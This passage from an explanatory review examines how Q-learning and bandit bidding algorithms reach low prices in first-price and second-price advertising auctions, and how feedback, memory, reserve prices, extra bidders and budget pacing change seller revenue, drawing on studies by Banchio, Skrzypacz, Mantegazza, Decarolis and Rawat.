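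**Both bidders earn less at 0.35 than they did at 0.30.** When both bid 0.35, each earns 0.325 on average, and their estimates for that bid drift towards 32.5. But Anna's estimate for 0.30 has hardly changed since she stopped bidding it, and is still close to 35. The estimate doesn't account for the fact that 0.30 was profitable only because Ben was bidding 0.30 too. Her software eventually goes back to 0.30 because its estimate is higher.

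The return to 0.30 depends partly on chance, because Anna earns nothing from that bid unless Ben lowers his bid too. His estimate for 0.30 is also lower than hers, since he left it after a string of losses. Banchio and Skrzypacz say that the two must happen to try lower bids at about the same time, and both then find that the old bid earns a good profit. They may also meet at a different bid. In one stretch of the long simulation, both bid 0.20 while their estimates for 0.25 and 0.30 slowly rose. When one of those estimates overtook the estimate for 0.20, they searched briefly and both ended up at 0.30.

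Ben bids differently after Anna's move because his own bid has stopped earning money, and the low prices return because both algorithms rely on outdated estimates, so neither is punishing the other. With full feedback, Anna's estimate for 0.30 would fall as soon as Ben moved to 0.35, and first-price bids became competitive in that version of the simulation. Banchio and Skrzypacz offer this account as an intuition based on their simulations and some theory, because they found it too hard to describe exactly how two algorithms with 19 estimates each evolve together.

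### More bidders, a reserve price and outside bids

The bidders rarely go all the way down to 0.05, even if low bids suit them both. Banchio and Skrzypacz suggest this is because 0.05 performs badly while the rival is still searching. Against a rival who bids at random, a bid of 0.50 wins about half the time, while a bid of 0.05 can never win outright and ties only about 5% of the time.

To test this, they let the algorithms also bid between −0.30 and 0. These bids can never win, so they amount to staying out of the auction. A bid of 0.05 now wins almost 30% of the time against a random rival. As expected, first-price bidders settled on the lowest winning bids more often, which made the seller worse off even though the bidders never settled on the negative bids.

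A reserve price has a similar side effect. Bids below the reserve can't win, so they work like the negative bids and make it easier for the algorithms to coordinate on bids just above it. With a reserve of 0.20, the first-price bids had roughly the same distribution as before, cut off at 0.20. The seller gained in runs where the price would have been lower, but the reserve did not raise the other bids. In the second-price auction, the reserve made no difference because the price was already competitive.

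A third bidder makes low first-price bids less common. Sharing the wins at 0.30 earns each of three bidders only 0.23 on average, while a bidder who raises its bid to 0.35 still earns 0.65, so outbidding the others gains more than it does with two bidders. Some of the three-bidder runs ended with bids of 0.95. When Banchio and Skrzypacz raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, no runs ended there, although the average bid was still higher than with two bidders. Second-price bidders still bid competitively at both discount factors.

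Real advertisers also face rivals who come and go. As a rough substitute, Banchio and Skrzypacz added an outside bid to every auction, drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the two algorithms both bid b, they beat the outsider with probability b, so their joint profit is

b × (1 − b)

By this formula, joint profit is highest, at 0.25, when both bid 0.50. Under the first-price rule, the algorithms most often bid 0.60 or 0.65, while second-price bidders again chose 0.95. Banchio and Skrzypacz write that bidding above 0.50 loses the first-price bidders a significant part of their gains from collusion. But their joint profit is still 0.24 at 0.60 and 0.23 at 0.65, while at 0.95 it would be less than 0.05. An outside bidder raises the first-price algorithms' bids but leaves them with most of the profit they could make together.

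### How far the result depends on the settings

In all these first-price simulations, the discount factor was close to 1, and in the main ones the algorithms started with very high estimates for every bid. Both choices affect the results. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* rebuilds the two-bidder market and reproduces the low first-price bids, then changes the settings. The table summarises the results of 100 runs of 500,000 auctions for each version.

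| Initial estimates | Discount factor | Exploration | First-price bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | Fades | Low, as in the original study |
| 100 | 0.99 | Constant | Cycle, often returning to low bids |
| 100 | 0.25 | Fades | Higher, closer to equilibrium |
| 0 | 0.99 | Constant | Reach the equilibrium |

The discount factor probably matters because it affects how easily a bidder can distinguish a better bid from luck in the ties. At a discount factor of 0.99, winning with a random bid of 0.35 is valued at 35.30, compared with 35 for staying at 0.30, an improvement of less than 1%. Luck in the ties typically moves the estimate for 0.30 by about 0.55 in either direction, which is enough to hide the gain. At a discount factor of 0.25, the win is valued at 0.77 and staying at 0.47, while luck moves the estimate by only about 0.06, so the better bid is much easier to recognise.

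Because these algorithms have no memory, the future term is also of little use to them. A designer could leave it out and would probably get an algorithm that finds profitable bids sooner.

High initial estimates are meant to prolong exploration. At a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate for a bid that always loses takes about 2,100 tries of that bid to fall from 100 to 35, if it stays among the highest. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* offers one possible reason why high initial estimates lead to low prices. Sharing the wins is worth 35 at a bid of 0.30 but only 2.5 at 0.95, so low shared bids may be more stable when estimates are high. As estimates fall from 100, they reach the values of the low shared bids first, and the algorithms may get stuck at those bids.

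Starting the estimates at zero probably also weakens the cycle. The estimates then grow over time, so the old estimate for an abandoned bid tends to be too low, whereas the return to 0.30 depends on an old estimate that is too high. This explanation is plausible, but the simulations do not isolate the mechanism.

Revenue also rises when the two Q-learners have different settings, as seems likely if advertisers buy their software from different companies. In a larger study that varies many settings, Rawat finds no significant average difference in revenue between the two rules when Q-learners have fixed, equal values. The number of bidders matters most. So Q-learning produces low first-price bids in one family of learners, but not in general.

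The original study has changed little in response. It was still a working paper in March 2024, according to Banchio's curriculum vitae (2024), though an extended abstract appeared in the proceedings of a 2022 conference. The September 2022 version mainly adds a test in which the two bidders value the item differently.

### Why equal values matter

The competitive result in the second-price auction depends on the losing bidder always being able to gain by bidding higher. When both bidders value the item at 1, Ben can profit even by matching a bid of 0.95, so Ben's algorithm will eventually rate a losing bid below a winning one.

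This is a consequence of the design. Banchio and Skrzypacz set the highest allowed bid just below the bidders' value so that no bidder would be indifferent between the equilibrium bid and a lower one. They did not want such indifference to drive their results. But indifference is what makes low prices possible in Kolumbus and Nisan's theorem on second-price bidders with unequal values.

Suppose instead that Ben's value is 0.83, as in the added test. If Anna bids 0.85 or more, Ben can win only by paying more than the item is worth to him. Bids of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.80 all lose and earn zero. Each loss slightly lowers the estimate for the bid he just made, until another losing bid has the highest estimate and his software switches to it. This can continue indefinitely. Any of these bids is an equilibrium reply to Anna's, and since the losing bid sets the price, the seller's revenue depends on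 which ones Ben makes.

He can still learn something when Anna explores. If she bids at random in one auction out of a thousand, Ben earns an average of 0.00034 per auction with his nearly truthful bid of 0.80 and 0.00024 with a bid of 0.40, a difference of only 0.0001. With equal values, matching Anna's 0.95 would earn him 0.025 on average, more than 70 times as much as either bid. Ben stops getting even this weak evidence once exploration fades out, as it does in the main simulations.

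In the simulations with values of 1 and 0.83, first-price bids stayed low and second-price bids clustered around the second-highest value, 0.83. Ben's software did not settle on a bid, but most of the pairs of bids were equilibria. Banchio and Skrzypacz take this as a sign that their finding holds when values are unequal, at least if the difference is not too large.

That is a fairly easy test, because a value of 0.83 is so close to 1 that only three of Anna's 19 possible bids (0.85, 0.90 and 0.95) leave Ben no way to profit. The high initial estimates probably made it easier too. They make both algorithms try every bid many times at the start, so Ben can win with his higher bids before Anna shuts him out, much as he could in Feng and colleagues' random phase. If his value were 0.50, ten of her bids would shut him out, and he would have less chance to learn before she found one of them. In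 Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation with values of 1 and 0.50, regret-minimising bidders paid the seller about 0.27 per auction, close to what Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners paid under the first-price rule.

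## Dominant strategies that Q-learners miss, and the effect of feedback

A second-price bidder who keeps losing may never learn to bid its value, because all its losing bids earn the same. Q-learners can also abandon an action that earns strictly more than the alternative, whatever the rival does. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) traces this to the same outdated estimates that keep first-price bids low. Full feedback keeps estimates up to date, so the paper suggests that sellers should tell bidders more about each auction. Simulations of search advertising suggest the opposite, and the difference seems to come mainly from what the algorithms remember.

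### Two learners in a prisoner's dilemma

Banchio and Mantegazza begin with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Anna and Ben each have $2 and decide separately whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, which is between 1 and 2, and they split it equally. Anyone who did not invest also keeps the original $2. If g is 1.8, they end up with these amounts:

| | Ben invests | Ben keeps his $2 |
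|---|---|---|
| Anna invests | 3.60 each | Anna 1.80, Ben 3.80 |
| Anna keeps her $2 | Anna 3.80, Ben 1.80 | 2.00 each |

Anna is always 0.20 better off if she keeps her money, so keeping it is strictly dominant. But if both players keep their money, each ends up with 2.00 instead of 3.60.

Two Q-learners played this game repeatedly, with own-result feedback and no memory of past rounds. They chose at random in 10% of rounds. When g was low, they learned to keep their money. When g was high, they invested most of the time, except for short periods when both kept their money.

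Suppose both are investing and earning 3.60. Half of the random choices are to keep the money, so each learner keeps it in 5% of rounds and earns 3.80 when it does. Its estimate for keeping slowly overtakes its estimate for investing. If Anna's software switches first, Ben earns only 1.80 by investing, so his software soon switches too, and both earn 2.00.

From then on, their estimates for keeping fall in nearly every round. Their estimates for investing change much more slowly because each learner now invests in only 5% of rounds, so these estimates still mostly reflect the time when both were investing. Soon investing has the higher estimate again, and both return to it at about the same time, so Anna rarely finds out how badly investing pays while Ben keeps his money.

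Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The learners make their random choices independently, but each one's payoff depends on what both do, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together.

### When learners find the dominant action

To prove results about these cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza replace the random updates with a smooth path on which each estimate moves at its average speed:

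speed = λ × probability of choosing the action × (average payoff + γ × highest estimate − current estimate)

This is a good approximation when the learners interact very often and each result changes an estimate only slightly. With 10% exploration, a learner chooses its preferred action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, so it updates its estimate for the preferred action 19 times as often.

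If both learners start with the same estimates, they always end up keeping their money when the exploration rate is at least

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

Below this threshold, some initial estimates lead both learners to keep their money, and others lead them to invest most of the time. The threshold is 18% when g is 1.2 and 67% when g is 1.8. Most studies use exploration rates of 10% or less. More exploration is needed at 1.8 because keeping the money earns only 0.20 more per round than investing, compared with 0.80 more at 1.2. Banchio and Mantegazza's formula implies that learners that explore 10% of the time and reach the cooperative outcome at 1.8 prefer investing about 99% of the time.

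The underlying problem is that the learners update some estimates faster than others. Banchio and Mantegazza define an action's relative learning rate as its share of the total speed of learning, which here is 95% for one action and 5% for the other. They prove that coupling can occur in any prisoner's dilemma for some range of unequal rates, and that this holds for many algorithms besides Q-learning.

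If the rates are equal, the learner finds the dominant action, whatever algorithms its rivals use. Full feedback makes the rates equal without extra exploration. With full feedback, Anna's software would calculate after every round that keeping the money was worth 0.20 more than investing it, and its estimate for keeping would end up higher.

Truthful bidding in a second-price auction is only weakly dominant, so the theorem also requires rivals to keep making every possible bid with at least some minimum probability. Kolumbus and Nisan's bidders had full feedback, but the weaker bidder stopped learning once the stronger one stopped making low bids.

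The prisoner's dilemma also raises a doubt about the random sales that Aggarwal and colleagues propose. Those sales make truthful bidding strictly dominant, which is enough for mean-based bidders, but Q-learners with own-result feedback can miss even a strictly dominant action.

### Does coupling last?

Xu and Zhao object in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) that spontaneous coupling relies on the two learners being synchronized. Banchio and Mantegazza's proofs do assume identical initial estimates. When they dropped this assumption, the paths became chaotic, but the learners still spent over 90% of the time with nearly equal estimates for the two actions. Their formula for the time spent cooperating also assumes equal exploration rates, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations when the rates differ.

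Xu and Zhao prove a result that seems to contradict coupling. In the long run, Q-learners that explore very rarely but never stop exploring spend almost all their time at the strict equilibrium, where either learner would lose by changing its action alone. The result holds for the prisoner's dilemma and for any mixture of first-price and second-price rules between two bidders with equal values, as long as the highest allowed bid is slightly below that value. Xu and Zhao conclude that low bids in simulations reflect too little learning.

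The two results describe different extremes. Banchio and Mantegazza shrink the size of each update and hold exploration constant, while Xu and Zhao shrink exploration and hold the update size constant. A simulation with ordinary settings lies between them. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's longest run, the first-price bidders still bid low after 100 million auctions with constant exploration, so Xu and Zhao's long-run result may apply too late to help a seller. The discount factor probably matters. Banchio and Skrzypacz used 0.99, whereas in Xu and Zhao's own simulations of a pricing market, learners with slight but constant exploration reached competitive prices when the discount factor was below 0.75.

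### Splitting keywords under the second-price rule

Banchio and Mantegazza also tested whether coupling can occur in second-price auctions. In their simulation, two advertisers, here Anna and Ben, can bid on three search keywords: Anna's brand name, Ben's brand name and a neutral term. An advertiser's ad gets a click 100% of the time on its own brand name, 60% on the neutral term and 20% on the rival's brand name. In every round, each advertiser draws a new value per click for each keyword, uniformly between 1 and 2. Each keyword has its own second-price auction with a reserve price of 1, and the winner pays per click.

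The Q-learning algorithm chooses only which of three keywords to bid on, which gives it eight possible combinations. Whenever it enters an auction, it bids the true value of a click. Entering all three auctions is dominant because a winner never pays more than a click is worth and has no budget to save.

The learners settled on this dominant strategy in more than half of the 50 runs. In 18 runs, each advertiser bid on its own brand name and the neutral term but not on the rival's brand name.

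Splitting the market this way doubles their profits. When both bid on a keyword, each wins half the time, and the winner's value is on average 1/3 above the price. Each therefore expects to earn 1/6, multiplied by its click rate. If they compete everywhere, each earns

(1 + 0.6 + 0.2) × 1/6 = 0.30

If they split the market, each is alone on its own brand name. It pays the reserve price of 1 for a click worth 1.5 on average, and still competes for the neutral term, so it earns

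1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.60

The same method gives the profits when only one of them holds back:

| Who bids on the rival's brand name | Anna's profit | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only Anna | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Anna gains only 0.03 by bidding on Ben's brand name, but Ben loses 0.33. In the simulation, one advertiser would eventually discover this small gain and start bidding on the rival's keyword. When its profit dropped, the rival went back to bidding on everything. Both then earned much less, but their estimates of the value of splitting stayed high, so they later returned to it together.

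The test shows that the second-price rule does not stop Q-learners from dividing up a set of auctions, even when every bid is truthful. The result resembles bid rotation, except that the advertisers divide the market by keyword instead of by turn and need no memory to do it. Because the bids were always truthful, the test does not show whether Q-learners would bid below their values.

In this example, though, the seller earns more when the advertisers split the market. When both bid on Anna's brand name, the price averages 1.33 per click, but Ben wins half the time and his ad rarely gets clicked, so the seller collects only 0.80. When Anna bids alone, her ad is always clicked and she pays 1.00. By this calculation, the seller earns 2.80 per round from the three keywords if the advertisers split them and 2.40 if they compete. The seller would lose from splitting if both advertisers had the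 same click rate on every keyword.

In Banchio and Skrzypacz's second-price auctions, Q-learners with equal values bid competitively. One likely reason for the difference is that they had 19 bids to choose from. To return to a low price, both would have to go back to similar low bids at the same time, and a bidder who stayed higher would have no reason to lower its bid.

### Full feedback in a first-price auction

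The theorem on dominant actions does not apply to first-price auctions, because they have no dominant bid. Banchio and Mantegazza's second theorem covers games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding strictly dominated actions. It does not apply either, because no first-price bid in Banchio and Skrzypacz's market is strictly dominated. The evidence for first-price auctions therefore comes from simulation.

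Banchio and Skrzypacz ran their first-price market 500 times with full feedback and otherwise standard settings. Bids settled around 0.90, one of this market's two equilibria. When bidders saw only their own results, the seller collected an average of 0.24.

Full feedback makes it much quicker to discover a better bid. Suppose both bidders are at 0.30, and Anna's estimate for 0.35 starts 2.5 below her estimate for 0.30. The future term is the same for both bids, so only their profits affect the gap between the two estimates:

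new gap = 0.95 × old gap + 0.05 × (0.65 − 0.35)

The estimate for a bid of 0.35 becomes the highest after 44 auctions. With own-result feedback, this takes about 44 random tries of that bid, which requires more than 800,000 auctions.

Feedback also makes it harder to return to the old bid. Once both bidders are at 0.35, each earns 0.325 on average and can see that a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing. The estimate for 0.30 falls below the estimate for 0.35 and stays there unless both bidders happen to try low bids at the same time. This occasionally happened in the simulations, but the bids soon climbed back, one step at a time.

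The algorithms compete because they take the rival's last bid as given and ignore how the rival will respond, which Banchio and Skrzypacz describe as a kind of shortsightedness. Competing lowers the bidders' combined profit, which is 0.76 per auction at a price of 0.24 but only 0.10 at a price of 0.90. Together they would earn more if their software ignored the extra information, so a seller cannot assume that disclosure alone will make bidders compete, even if it publishes the minimum winning bid as Google does.

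### How little a seller has to reveal

Publishing every bid would give learners full feedback, but Banchio and Mantegazza worry that it could also help bidders collude. They therefore look for the smallest disclosure that still leads learners to bid truthfully. They call an auction learning-robust if truthful bidding is dominant and the feedback is good enough for learners to find it.

They prove that suitable feedback exists for any auction in which truthful bidding is dominant. The feedback that reveals the least is a menu, which lists the outcomes a bidder could have obtained with other bids. For a single item, the menu is just the price at which the bidder could have won.

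Suppose Ben's value is 6, he bids 3 in a second-price auction, and he loses. If the seller tells him that the winning bid was 5, he can work out that any bid above 5 would have earned him 1. If it was 8, he can work out that outbidding it would have cost him 2. He doesn't need to know who won or what the other losers bid. The winner already knows the highest rival bid from the price, so the seller only has to tell the losers what the winner bid.

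The same approach works when the seller has several items. Banchio and Mantegazza's example is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price rule by charging each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. A search engine sells two advertising slots, one bringing 100 clicks and the other 80. If the three highest bids per click are 10, 6 and 4, the winner of the second slot pays 80 × 4 = 320. The winner of the first slot pays 320 plus 20 × 6 = 120 for the 20 additional clicks, or 440 in total.

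A losing bidder needs only two prices to evaluate every other bid it could have made. The second slot would have cost it 80 × 6 = 480, and the first would have cost 480 + 20 × 10 = 680. The seller does not need to disclose any of the other losing bids.

A menu keeps estimates up to date, but it still can't help a losing bidder whose rival never bids low.

### When the seller earns more by revealing less

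Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about disclosure in *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*. They simulate the generalised second-price auction, which search engines use to sell several advertising slots at once. The highest bidder gets the best slot, the second-highest bidder gets the next, and so on, and each pays the next-highest bid per click. Truthful bidding is not dominant in this auction, because a bidder may prefer a cheaper slot lower down.

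Three advertisers value a click at 3, 2 and 1. The first slot brings five clicks and the second brings two. In the competitive benchmark, the middle advertiser bids 1.6 and the lowest bids 1, so the seller earns 5 × 1.6 + 2 × 1 = 10.

Decarolis and colleagues compared two disclosure policies. If the seller reveals all the bids, each algorithm uses full feedback and also remembers the three bids from the previous auction. It needs a separate set of 15 estimates for each of the 3,375 combinations of past bids, or 50,625 estimates in all. If the seller reveals nothing, each algorithm uses own-result feedback, has no memory and needs 15 estimates.

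The seller earned 7.20 on average when it revealed the bids and 8.76 when it did not, which is 22% more. But the two policies changed both feedback and memory. Decarolis and colleagues also ran versions that separate the two:

| Feedback | Memory | Discount factor | Average bids | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | 0.95 | 2.03, 1.20, 0.60 | 7.20 |
| Full | Yes | 0 | 2.46, 1.47, 0.61 | 8.57 |
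| Full | No | 0.95 | 2.49, 1.49, 0.60 | 8.65 |
| Own result | No | 0.95 | 2.22, 1.51, 0.61 | 8.76 |

Among algorithms without memory, full feedback lowered revenue by 0.11, well within the margin of error. Adding memory lowered it by a further 1.45, but only if the algorithms also gave weight to future rewards. Banchio and Skrzypacz's algorithms had no memory, so their results do not contradict these findings.

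Decarolis and colleagues consider the version with full feedback but no memory unrealistic, because an advertiser who can see past bids has no reason to ignore them. But memory slows learning. The simulations with memory ran for 15 million auctions, compared with one million for those without it.

The payment rule probably explains why full feedback raised revenue in the first-price auction but not here. The lowest advertiser never won a slot at convergence, so all its bids from 0.2 to 1.0 earned zero, and full feedback only confirmed this. The advertiser kept choosing among these five bids, averaging about 0.6 in every version. Exploration also faded out in these simulations, so its rivals stopped making the low bids that could have taught it to bid its value.

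### How memory lowered the bids

With memory, the middle advertiser always settled on a bid of 1.2, the lowest bid above the bottom advertiser's value. The bottom advertiser pays nothing for any losing bid, and that bid sets the middle advertiser's price. According to Decarolis and colleagues, the middle advertiser learns to keep its own bid low so that the bids below it stay low. Most of the benefit goes to the top advertiser, which pays the middle advertiser's bid on five clicks. Its profit is 9.00 with memory and full feedback, compared with 7.46 without them.

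When Decarolis and colleagues forced the middle advertiser to bid 1.6 for one auction, the bottom advertiser responded with a higher bid. All three returned to their usual bids within about five auctions. The bottom advertiser's response resembles a punishment, but the middle advertiser gains nothing by bidding 1.6, because it wins the same slot at the same price. If the top advertiser bids 1.8, the middle one 1.2 and the bottom one at most 1.0, none can gain by changing its bid alone, so their low bids are an equilibrium of a single auction and need no enforcement.

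Memory lowers bids in the VCG auction too, although truthful bidding is dominant there. The middle advertiser, which values a click at 2, bid 1.94 when the algorithms saw only their own results and 1.21 when they had full feedback and memory. The seller earned 8.30 in the first case and 6.02 in the second, and would have earned 10 if everyone had bid truthfully.

A companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, 2024), includes an ordinary second-price auction with one slot and two advertisers, who value a click at 2 and 1. Q-learners with memory bid an average of 1.87 and 0.65, so the seller received 0.65 per click instead of the competitive price of 1. The losing advertiser seems to have learned very little about which losing bid was best, since picking at random among its five bids from 0.2 to 1.0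 would have produced an average of 0.60. Kolumbus and Nisan found something similar for a different kind of algorithm.

The price in that one-slot auction rose to about 1.04 per click when the advertisers used neural networks that were given what every bid would have earned. The same change raised revenue with two slots but lowered it in all four examples with three or more. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the type of algorithm changed along with the amount of information.

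### Can disclosed bids help bidders police each other?

Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that disclosing the winning bid could help bidders collude if advertisers switch to software that remembers recent bids. For example, if two bidders in a second-price auction collude by both bidding the minimum, the price does not reveal when one of them cheats by bidding more, but a disclosed winning bid would.

The menu has the same problem. With two bidders, the highest rival bid is the only rival bid, so the smallest disclosure that lets learners compare all their bids reveals as much as publishing everything. With more bidders, the menu hides who made the winning bid, but Ben can return to competitive bidding without knowing who that was.

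Hiding the bids would make this scheme harder to enforce, but learners without memory would then have to rely on outdated estimates. Hiding bids would also do little to prevent turn-taking, which two bidders can enforce without seeing any bids.

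## Simulations with other algorithms, budgets and goals

In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, the seller earned about four times as much from second-price auctions as from first-price auctions, but most of those simulations used two Q-learners with the same settings. Simulations with other bidders rarely show such a large gap, and in some the seller earns more from first-price auctions. Rawat tested several kinds of algorithm and found that second-price auctions earned the seller more than first-price auctions with four learning bidders, had no consistent advantage with two, and earned less when bidders were spreading a budget over many auctions.

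### Ten settings at once

The March 2026 version of Rawat's paper starts with Q-learners that always value the item at 1. Rawat varied ten settings with two options each, including the auction format, the number of bidders (two or four), the discount factor (0 or 0.95), the reserve price (0 or 0.5), the type of feedback, and whether the algorithms remember the last winning bid. He ran half of the 1,024 possible combinations twice each. Every run lasted 100,000 auctions, with 11 allowed bids from 0 to 1, and revenue is the average over the last 1,000 auctions.

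Average revenue was 0.819 in the first-price auctions and 0.813 in the second-price auctions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having four bidders instead of two raised revenue by 0.17, about 28 times the difference between the two formats. Raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.95 lowered revenue by 0.09.

The similar averages hide differences that cancel out. Rawat also estimated how the effect of the format changes with each of the other settings. Those estimates imply the following average revenues:

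| Setting | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Two bidders | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Four bidders | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Discount factor 0 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Discount factor 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Two second-price bidders paid 0.70 here, compared with 0.95 in Banchio and Skrzypacz's market, probably because the highest allowed bid now equals the item's value. When one bidder bids 1, the other earns nothing whatever it bids, so it may keep bidding low, like the weaker bidder in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations.

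More bidders reduce this problem. If the losers bid at random between 0 and 1, the average price is 0.50 with one loser and 0.75 with three.

The spread of results fits this explanation, although Rawat did not test it. First-price auctions earned about 0.07 more than second-price auctions at the 10th percentile of revenue and about 0.09 less at the 90th, as one would expect if some second-price runs reached the full value while others got stuck with a loser bidding low.

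### The gap for two patient bidders

Banchio and Skrzypacz studied two patient bidders who saw only their own results. Rawat's estimates can be combined to predict the gap between the formats for bidders like these. Each estimate is half the difference that a setting makes, so they add up to half the gap:

0.003 (format) + 0.028 (two bidders) − 0.022 (patience) − 0.019 (own-result feedback) = −0.010

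The first-price auction should therefore earn about 0.02 less than the second-price auction. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, it earned 0.71 less.

The feedback estimate may have the wrong sign. According to Rawat's list of settings, algorithms given only their own results earned the seller 0.07 more than algorithms given full feedback. They also settled sooner, produced steadier prices and shared the wins more evenly. Full feedback is more likely to have these effects, so the two labels may be swapped.

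Swapping the labels changes the predicted gap from −0.02 to +0.06, though the gap is small either way. The printed labels fit one earlier finding, that own-result feedback reduces first-price revenue more than second-price revenue, but the published estimates are not enough to determine which labelling is right.

### Why the 2022 gap almost disappears

One reason is that few of the runs resemble the 2022 simulations. Only about four of the 1,024 combine a first-price auction with two patient bidders, own-result feedback, no memory, no reserve price, high initial estimates and the same kind of random exploration. Half of the runs use a discount factor of 0, and half have a reserve price of 0.5, which rules out sale prices as low as 0.24.

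Rawat's bidders also explore far more than Banchio and Skrzypacz's. They start by choosing every bid at random, and the share of random bids falls to 1% over the first 90,000 auctions. If it falls in a straight line, each bidder makes about 45,000 random bids in that period. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders made about 125 in a run of a million auctions. With so much exploration, bidders are less likely to keep outdated estimates for bids they have abandoned. Such estimates kept first-price bids low in the 2022 simulations.

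This long random phase probably also explains why the initial estimates had almost no average effect on revenue, although they mattered a lot in the earlier two-bidder simulations. It also favors first-price auctions when revenue is measured over the whole run. While bidders are still experimenting, a first-price auction collects the higher of two random bids between 0 and 1, which averages 0.67, and a second-price auction collects the lower, which averages 0.33. Over all 100,000 auctions, the first-price rule earned about 0.05 more.

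The size of the bid steps probably matters less. Rawat's steps are 0.10, twice as large as in the 2022 market, but the ranking of the settings stayed much the same with 6 or 21 allowed bids instead of 11.

### When values change

In Rawat's next experiments, each bidder receives a new signal between 0 and 1 in every auction. In a third of the runs, the signal is the bidder's private value. In the rest, the value also depends on the rivals' signals, which can account for up to half of it. The signals are independent, so the two auction rules should yield the same revenue in equilibrium.

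Rawat tested Q-learners and two kinds of contextual bandit. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that bases each bid on information such as its current signal and takes no account of later auctions.

One of them, LinUCB, assumes that the average profit from a given bid rises linearly with the signal. For example, a first-price bid of 0.5 that wins 60% of the time earns an average of 0.18 if the item is worth 0.8 and 0.06 if it is worth 0.6. LinUCB can therefore use results at one value to estimate the profit from the same bid at another. It adds a bonus to the estimates for bids it has rarely tried, then makes the bid with the highest total.

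The other, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible profit at random for each bid and places the bid with the highest draw. The draws vary more for bids it has less data on, so those bids sometimes have the highest draw.

The table shows the average revenues that the published estimates imply. The last row gives equilibrium revenue without a reserve price, although half of the bandit runs had a reserve of 0.3.

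| Algorithm | Two bidders, first-price | Two bidders, second-price | Four bidders, first-price | Four bidders, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| LinUCB | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Across both market sizes, first-price auctions earned 11% less revenue than second-price auctions with Q-learning, 19% less with LinUCB and 9% less with Thompson sampling. Most of the difference comes from the markets with four bidders. With two Q-learners, the two formats earned about the same, and both earned more than the equilibrium revenue.

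The estimates in Rawat's tables imply that the first-price shortfall among Q-learners is larger with four bidders than with two, although Rawat writes that it is smaller. The averages over whole runs also imply a larger shortfall with four. Two Q-learners paid 0.53 under the first-price rule and 0.46 under the second-price rule, while four paid 0.56 and 0.58. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that a third bidder made low first-price bids less common, so the effect of extra bidders on the gap is still uncertain.

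Memory of the last winning bid had mixed effects too. It raised revenue by 0.04 when Q-learners had fixed values and lowered it by 0.10 when their values changed. An algorithm that already keeps separate estimates for each signal needs 11 times as many if it also tracks the last winning bid, so the drop could come from slower learning. It could also come from coordination, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

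### The earlier version of the study

Rawat reached a different conclusion in the January 2025 version, titled *Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions*. In three experiments with 500 trials each, the first-price rule lowered revenue by 0.09 for Q-learners with fixed values, 0.12 for Q-learners with changing values, and 0.21 for LinUCB. Rawat concluded that second-price auctions tend to do better in a wide variety of settings, and suggested that sellers might favour them. In the 2026 version, Rawat instead advises sellers to choose a format based on the software their bidders use.

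Much of the first-price loss in the 2025 version depended on how the Q-learners explored. With fixed values, the loss was 0.14 when they occasionally picked a bid completely at random, and 0.03 under Boltzmann exploration, which chooses bids with higher estimates more often. For the 2026 version, Rawat rescaled Boltzmann exploration to make the two methods more comparable, and the choice between them no longer had a significant effect on the gap.

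The earlier version also included markets with six bidders and, for fixed values, used no reserve price above 0.3. With so many changes, it is hard to tell which one removed the first-price loss. The finding that the format makes no difference on average therefore applies to one particular mix of settings. The second-price lead among LinUCB bidders is more convincing because it appears in both versions.

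### Bidding with a budget

All the bidders so far could spend without limit, but advertisers usually set a budget for a campaign. With a budget, truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy in a second-price auction.

Suppose Anna has 6 to spend on two items, each worth 10 to her. The highest rival bid is 6 for the first item and 2 for the second. If she bids truthfully, she buys the first item for 6, makes a profit of 4 and has no money left for the second. If she bids 5 each time, she loses the first item but buys the second for 2, for a profit of 8.

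Bidding software handles this with budget pacing, which raises or lowers all of a bidder's bids so that the money lasts for the whole campaign. Rawat tested a standard rule for a bidder who wants to maximise profit:

bid = value ÷ (1 + μ)

Here μ is an estimate of the profit that another dollar of budget would bring later. If μ is 1, spending a dollar now costs Anna that dollar plus a dollar of future profit, so she should pay no more than 5 for an item worth 10. The software raises μ when it spends too fast and lowers it when it spends too slowly.

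Rawat also included value-maximising bidders, who want to buy as much value as their budget allows and do not care about leftover money. They bid value ÷ μ, so they can bid more than an item is worth when they have plenty to spend. In a separate experiment, a controller compared spending so far with a steady spending schedule and adjusted bids to between 1% and 150% of value.

Each pacing experiment had 512 runs, each with 100 campaigns of 1,000 auctions. A tight budget was a quarter of the items' expected total value to the bidder, and a loose budget was equal to that value. Revenue was 9% higher under the first-price rule than under the second-price rule when bidders used μ, and 29% higher when they used the controller.

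The extra revenue depended on the bidders' goals and budgets. Among bidders who used μ, the first-price rule earned about 730 more per campaign from profit-maximisers but only about 3 more from value-maximisers (average revenue was about 4,260). With the controller, it earned about 1,700 more when budgets were loose and 130 more when they were tight.

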